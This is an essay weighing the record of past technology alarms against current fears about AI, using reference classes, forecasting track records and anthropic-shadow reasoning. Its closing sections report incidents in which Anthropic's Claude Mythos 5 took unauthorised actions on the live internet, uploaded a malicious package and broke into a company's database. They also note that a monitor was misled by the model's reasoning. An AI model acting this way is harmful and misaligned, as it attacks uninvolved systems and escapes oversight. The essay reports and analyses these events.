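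The other reading is that much of the Y2K preparation was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on it than the United States or Britain and had no wave of breakdowns. The many small American firms that had made no preparations didn't have one either. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

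Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that spent little depended less on computers, started late with cheaper tools, and used software that American companies had already corrected. The last point weakens the comparison between countries, because a bank in Milan could install a patch written in Seattle, whereas Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide in the United States did not protect pregnancies in Germany. Even so, Italy had few problems, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that any country that neglected the bug would stop functioning. The bug was real, but the worst forecasts were probably wrong, and much of the money spent on repairs seems to have achieved very little.

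### Cars

Many critics of the horseless carriage correctly warned that cars would kill people, though collections of old technology fears routinely make fun of them. In 1921, about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The rate fell to 5.5 by 1966 and to about 1.2 by 2024, a drop of 95% since 1921. Annual deaths still tripled, from about 13,000 to 39,000, because Americans now drive about sixty times as far.

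Safety rules don't account for all of this improvement. Congress passed the first major federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The death rate had been falling by about 3.2% a year before then, and has fallen by about 2.6% a year since. Better roads, traffic lights, driving tests, brakes and emergency medicine had all helped, some through regulation and some through ordinary engineering. Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new rules had saved no lives on balance, because drivers who felt safer took more risks.

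Later studies mostly contradicted him. Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The technologies saved about 27,600 lives in 2012 alone. Without them, that year's death rate would have been about 2.1 per 100 million miles instead of 1.1. The rate in 1960 was 5.1, so the technologies account for roughly a quarter of the drop in deaths per mile since then, or about two-fifths if the drop is measured proportionally.

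The rules don't account for even all of that, because manufacturers introduced some of the equipment before anyone required it. But Kahane's count also leaves out drink-driving laws and safer roads. The effect of seat belt laws is easier to isolate because American states adopted them at different times. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used those differences and found that belt use saved lives, though fewer than the agency claimed. They found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. So cars became safer partly through trial and error, in which a great many people died, and partly because critics pushed for rules.

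### When prevention is an excuse

Anyone whose prediction failed can say that the warning prevented the harm. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that people would probably change what they do, and so avert the disaster, if given a strong enough argument that something will kill everyone. That may well be true, but the same reasoning could excuse any false alarm. Anyone who claims that a warning prevented harm has to identify an action that came after the warning and was big enough to matter, and ideally show that people who didn't take it fared worse.

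Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine cannot be credited with preventing the harm it predicted. In 1968 he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". High-yielding wheat helped prevent famine in India and Pakistan, but plant breeders had begun developing it long before his book, and he had said that no such effort would be enough.

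The American swine flu campaign of 1976 also doesn't count as a warning that prevented the harm it predicted. As Hansen and Tickner recount, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill that January with a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died after a forced march. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans got the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. The vaccine wasn't the reason, since the virus also failed to spread among the other 160 million Americans or abroad.

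The campaign led to about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in all. Some 25 to 30 people died. The government stopped the campaign in December.

Ford's advisers had reason to worry. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost about $7 billion, while the vaccine programme was to cost $135 million. If the vaccine prevented only half of such losses, a 4% chance of a similar pandemic would be enough for it to pay for itself on average. That justified making the vaccine, but was a much weaker reason to inject it at once. One member of the advisory committee suggested stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. A few members, including the head of the Center for Disease Control, reportedly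 rejected it during a break because they feared distribution would take too long.

### What precaution can cost

Germany's nuclear phase-out probably killed far more people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest, and the last three shut in April 2023. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate how the power system would have run had the reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. That figure comes from a modelled counterfactual, like the world without the Montreal Protocol, and depends on assumptions about how deadly small amounts of pollution are. But the estimated costs of the phase-out were many times larger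 than even high estimates of the benefits from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

Critics make a similar charge about the United States, where utilities stopped ordering reactors after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and went on burning fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that money mattered more than fear. Utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, as borrowing costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. That's a fair reply for the United States, but it doesn't defend the German government, which ordered working reactors to close.

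Whether the precautionary principle is to blame depends on the version. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, contrast weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration is relatively weak. It covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Wingspread Statement, from a conference of scientists, lawyers and activists, is stronger. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment and requires the people proposing an activity to prove that it is safe.

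The early limits on CFCs fit the Rio wording well, because the predicted harm was grave, the mechanism was plausible, and other ways to propel deodorant were cheap. The strong form of the precautionary principle gives no usable answer about German reactors, because neither their owners nor the owners of the coal plants that replaced them could prove their plants safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the general objection that if every option carries some risk, a rule against risk forbids all of them, including the precaution. In practice, officials apply the rule to whichever danger they are looking at. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European laws and court rulings and found that lawmakers followed the European Commission's guidance inconsistently, while judges more reliably asked for plausible evidence of a hazard.

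### Resistance as a signal

People who resist a technology can be wrong about the danger and still draw attention to something that needs fixing. Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, has compared resistance to pain, which signals where something is wrong so the body can respond. In *Technophobia*, Bauer (1995) objects to treating such resistance as an illness. Nineteenth-century doctors used the diagnosis "siderodromophobia" for fevers after train journeys, frenzy at the sight of a locomotive, and railway workers' aversion to their work. A doctor who diagnosed an engine driver with it had little reason to ask about conditions on the engine.

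The dispute over nitrites in cured meat fits Bauer's view. In the 1970s scientists found that these preservatives can form carcinogens in the body, and critics of regulation later listed the alarm among the great unfounded scares. A ban would have been a mistake, since nitrites prevent botulism. Instead of banning them, Hansen and Tickner report, US officials required less nitrite in bacon from 1978, and additives that block the carcinogens. Over about twenty years the industry cut the nitrite left in cured meat to a fifth of its former level, without losing protection against botulism.

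But the comparison with pain can excuse too much. Almost any product improves over time, so its opponents can always claim some of the credit. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine didn't reveal a fault for its makers to fix, and they left more children vulnerable to measles. Bauer's view would be hard to defend if the public resisted harmless products as often as harmful ones, or if products that met resistance became safer no faster than those that didn't. Nobody seems to have made that comparison across many technologies. Asbestos doesn't fit his view well, because it met little popular resistance during the decades when factory inspectors and doctors were documenting the damage. The poor record of citizen advocates in Mazur's count doesn't fit well either.

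## What the fuller history says about AI

In Mazur's count, 58% of the alarms proved true and the rest false, so the newness of AI is not a good reason to dismiss or accept a warning about it. The 58% is not the probability of an AI disaster, because the count covers health hazards, whereas people who fear AI predict anything from lost office jobs to human extinction.

### Which past cases AI resembles

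Anyone who uses history to estimate the odds for AI has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases to compare it with. The archive chooses a new one with almost every post. In March 2026, it compared New York's move to ban AI legal advice with an earlier ban on free legal advice over the radio. McKenzie chose the overpopulation scare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor chose electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

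If AI is like novels and the Walkman, a new warning about it is probably false, though nobody has counted how many warnings about such things proved false. If AI is like the products in Mazur's sample, the hazard is slightly more likely than not to be real. Nuclear weapons can't be used to estimate how often warnings prove right, because they are a single case and the danger isn't over.

Suppose that 5% of fears about novels and the like are right (an invented figure). Someone who thinks AI is half like a novel and half like a chemical would put the chance that a warning is true at (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 58%), or about 32%. Someone who thinks it is nine-tenths like a novel would get about 10%. The estimate depends mostly on the weights, which come from a view of what AI is that old newspapers can't provide.

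It helps to separate the fears, as Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* does with de Strata, a monk and scribe who attacked the printing press. He feared for public morals as a monk and for his income as a scribe, and these two predictions have different records.

| Fear about AI | Closest past cases | How the old warnings did |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Scribes, textile workers | Often right about the trade, wrong about general ruin |
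| Harm to children's minds | Novels, television, the Walkman | Nobody has counted |
| Cyberattack | Early hacking tools, the year 2000 bug | Real faults, exaggerated forecasts |
| Extinction | Nuclear weapons | Right about the arms race, wrong so far about nuclear war |

People can dispute every row. A chatbot that keeps children talking for hours, for instance, might belong with cigarettes. Some defenders of AI accept the first row. A column in The Washington Times (2026) calls worries about disparities in wealth and opportunity reasonable, and says that progress has always produced them.

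Other defenders judge technology as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) appeals to history as a reminder that technology makes lives better. On balance it surely has, but the twentieth century brought leaded gasoline as well as antibiotics, and a regulator can't tell from the overall record which of the two a new product resembles.

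### Who is giving the warnings

For Mazur, the best sign that a warning was true was that it came from ordinary research rather than from government or a campaign. AI warnings are hard to sort this way. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute is a government body whose staff do research, so its report fits both the research and government categories.

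Five days earlier, Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models got into real computer systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Manufacturers seldom report problems with their own products. The makers of leaded gasoline and CFCs insisted for years that theirs were safe.

Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, offers the cynical explanation that scare stories attract attention and investment, so "it pays them to have the scare stories out there". That is plausible when an executive says that next year's product could end the world. It explains less about the longer account of the incidents that Anthropic (2026) published in September, in which the company admits that its pre-release checks had missed the problem and that its July explanation had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Still, Anthropic also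 uses the account to argue for a coordinated slowing of AI development, and a suspicious reader could see a commercial motive in that.

The company's critics have stakes too. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) says that a catastrophe from a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend) is much more likely than one from a malignant AI. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright suits over AI. That stake is a good reason to check the claim, but it may still be true.

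Warnings of extinction do worse on Mazur's main sign. Some come from eminent researchers such as Bengio, but they are forecasts rather than research results, such as a finding of tumours in rats. They also come amid many other alarms about AI, which was a bad sign in Mazur's sample. On his evidence, their shrillness has no bearing on whether they are right. These signs come from a few health scares, and AI is a very different subject, so they can only shift the odds a little.

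### Judging the warners by their forecasts

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) proposes asking whose predictions have come true. His best example on the worried side is Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. On the other side, Ed Zitron declared in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong.

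Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman says events are running five months ahead of it. He cites a finding by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

Bregman's comparison is better evidence than clippings about bicycles because it concerns AI and the people now arguing about it. But he picked one very good forecaster and one very bad one after the outcomes were known, the same mistake the archive makes. Zitron's errors also don't count against people who expect AI to improve but doubt that it will lead to catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, for example, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

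The bigger problem, as Bregman acknowledges, is that Kokotajlo's correct predictions are about what AI can do. Someone in 1830 who correctly predicted faster trains could still have been wrong about passengers suffocating. The early steps of *AI 2027* are coming true, which is more reason to worry about the later ones, but the step from very capable AI to mass death is still untested.

The same test is awkward for the archive. In 2023 McKenzie mocked the assumption that a superhuman system was "anywhere close to being built". Bregman notes that by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. McKenzie did ask one good question, about the date by which Yudkowsky would admit he had been wrong, but Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving dates.

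The political scientist John Mueller has a similar complaint about people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. If nothing happens, Mueller (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, they can say they were 90% right. Such a forecast is indeed nearly impossible to score. Someone who considers a 10% risk and no risk equally likely, and then lives through the decade, should still think it 47% likely that the 10% was correct.

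### Failed apocalypses and the anthropic shadow

Mueller mainly argues that people have been predicting the end of civilisation for a century. In 1979, for example, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, follows the pattern from interwar fears of modern weapons through nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to AI. Landau-Taylor says that thinkers first show a disaster is possible in principle, then they and their popularisers claim without good grounds that it is near, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest.

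That jump from "possible" to "soon" is worth checking for, and Landau-Taylor grants that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits. His list is weaker as statistics. It has only five failed predictions, and even if they were a random sample, zero out of five would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 45% of such predictions coming true. Global warming also isn't over. In the interwar case, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The prediction failed only in that civilisation survived, and the war killed more people than any other in history.

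No such list could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". They claimed that it makes events that could cause extinction look rarer in the historical record than they are. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the record does not have this bias.

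Both papers use supervolcanoes as the example. In each period there is a chance *P* of an eruption, and humanity survives each eruption with chance *Q*. Suppose *P* is 1/2 and *Q* is 1/10. Histories with many eruptions rarely leave survivors, so those who do survive will probably look back on unusually few. The share of past periods with an eruption that they should expect to find is:

*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 1/11

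The true chance is 5.5 times higher, so it seems that survivors who find one eruption in 11 periods should suspect the real risk is far above 1/11.

Thomas replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors might find exactly one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether *P* is 1/11 or 1/2. Humanity was about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if *P* is 1/11 as if it is 1/2. Given that humanity survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if *P* is 1/2 as if it is 1/11. Dividing 280 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11, exactly the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips.

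This works for any numbers. The probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to:

*P*^*k* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*) × *Q*^*k*

The last factor is the same whatever *P* is, so it cancels out when the survivors compare one value of *P* with another.

Thomas argues that survivors can learn from their survival even though they were bound to see it. Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout and could have seen it die. The Martian can obviously learn from the Earth's survival, and an Earthling who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion. Thomas expects some philosophers to object to the argument's use of ordinary reasoning about chance for events that affect how many observers there will be.

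Another of Thomas's examples shows why humanity's survival is better evidence than the archive. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet, because there would be ten to find even if it were unhealthy. If ten young people on the diet were picked at random and all reached 100, that would be much better evidence that the diet is healthy. Anslow's collection is like the search for centenarians, but humanity's survival isn't, because nobody chose our planet after seeing how it turned out.

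If Thomas is right, the defenders can fairly count our survival as evidence that earlier technologies were unlikely to kill everyone. Our survival is much weaker evidence about AI, because the argument assumes a constant risk, and Thomas says we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe. The risk from technology may well be rising. Nielsen argues that science keeps giving small groups more power to do damage, and Landau-Taylor agrees that technology's ability to destroy grows over time.

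### Whether AI allows a second try

Most dangerous technologies became safer after accidents. According to Palladium's summary, Yudkowsky thinks superhuman AI can't be made safer this way, because it would exterminate humanity unless researchers align its goals with ours on the first try.

The two sides disagree about how likely an AI failure is to be unrecoverable. Suppose engineers need *k* failures to learn how to make a technology safe, and each failure has a chance *r* of being unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)^*k*. For cars, *r* was zero, so the chance was 100% however large *k* was. With 20 failures, the chance is 82% if *r* is 1%, and about one in a million if *r* is 50%. We can't learn what *r* is for AI from the history of engines.

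Defenders have good examples of harms that were later corrected. Landau-Taylor points out that industry learned to clean up smog, rivers and acid rain at a bearable cost. He adds that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory in the 1970s, so these are partly examples of warnings that worked. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", but someone has to take the danger seriously before society makes that decision.

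Kapoor and colleagues have a more developed answer. They think that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They want many layers of defence, with alignment as only one of them, and say the most neglected layer is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. That neglect may not last, as Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience.

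Resilience makes sense against fraud, cyberattacks and most other harms people expect from AI, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's warning about extinction, because no one could recover from that. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, so society would have a chance to step in. But Anthropic's incidents happened in tests, and one of the models involved was for internal research only.

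Those incidents count against the idea that AI will fail badly without warning, because people survived and studied them. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. That is real progress, though 30% is still alarming. But trial and error works only if somebody notices the errors, and Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

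For the same reason, it matters who holds the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare demands for strong proof before any AI regulation with the tactics that helped the tobacco industry delay action in the 1960s. They propose that the first rules aim to produce evidence about the risks. The comparison is unfair to people who ask for evidence in good faith, and the swine flu campaign of 1976 shows what can happen when officials don't wait for it. But the comparison fits cases where the manufacturer controls the research, as happened with leaded gasoline for forty years. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and missed one of the four the first time. It has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

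### SATAN and Mythos

In June 2026, Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* compared the ongoing fear of Claude Mythos, which can find security holes in software, with the reaction to a program called SATAN in 1995. FIRE, a free speech organisation, sponsored the post.

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a program that scanned computers for weaknesses. They put it on the internet for anyone to download, hoping that administrators would find and fix their own security holes. The security expert Donn Parker compared this to handing out rocket launchers at libraries and schools, and expected to see the internet "completely wrecked". People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks, and no such collapse followed.

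The post is fairer than the archive's critics might expect. It quotes Farmer's own prediction of "serious damage to some people" and says that the internet didn't become as secure as SATAN's creators had hoped. It also notes that Mythos, unlike SATAN, can repair the holes it finds, which strengthens the case for sharing it widely. It ends by asking whether this time is different.

In some ways they are. *What SATAN Is* (1995), which the program's makers posted before its release, says that SATAN recognised several common problems and reported them "without actually exploiting them". SATAN also added little to what attackers could already get. Christopher Klaus told a security mailing list that his free scanner made many more checks than SATAN. He was promoting his own product, but if he was right, Parker overestimated how much difference SATAN would make.

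Mythos 5 did exploit what it found. In the worst incident in Anthropic's September account, testers gave the model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. Parker feared what people would do with SATAN, but nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack that company.

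This fell far short of a wrecked internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide evidence or pursued goals beyond the exercise. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, rejects the idea that AIs are rebelling but grants that they pose risks, and the September account is compatible with that view.

The post appeared six weeks before Anthropic disclosed the first incidents, so Anslow couldn't have considered them. The final outcome may not settle the argument. Anyone could download SATAN, so its release was a fair test of Parker's prediction. But Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos, so if no disaster follows, that could mean the alarm was false or that the restrictions worked.
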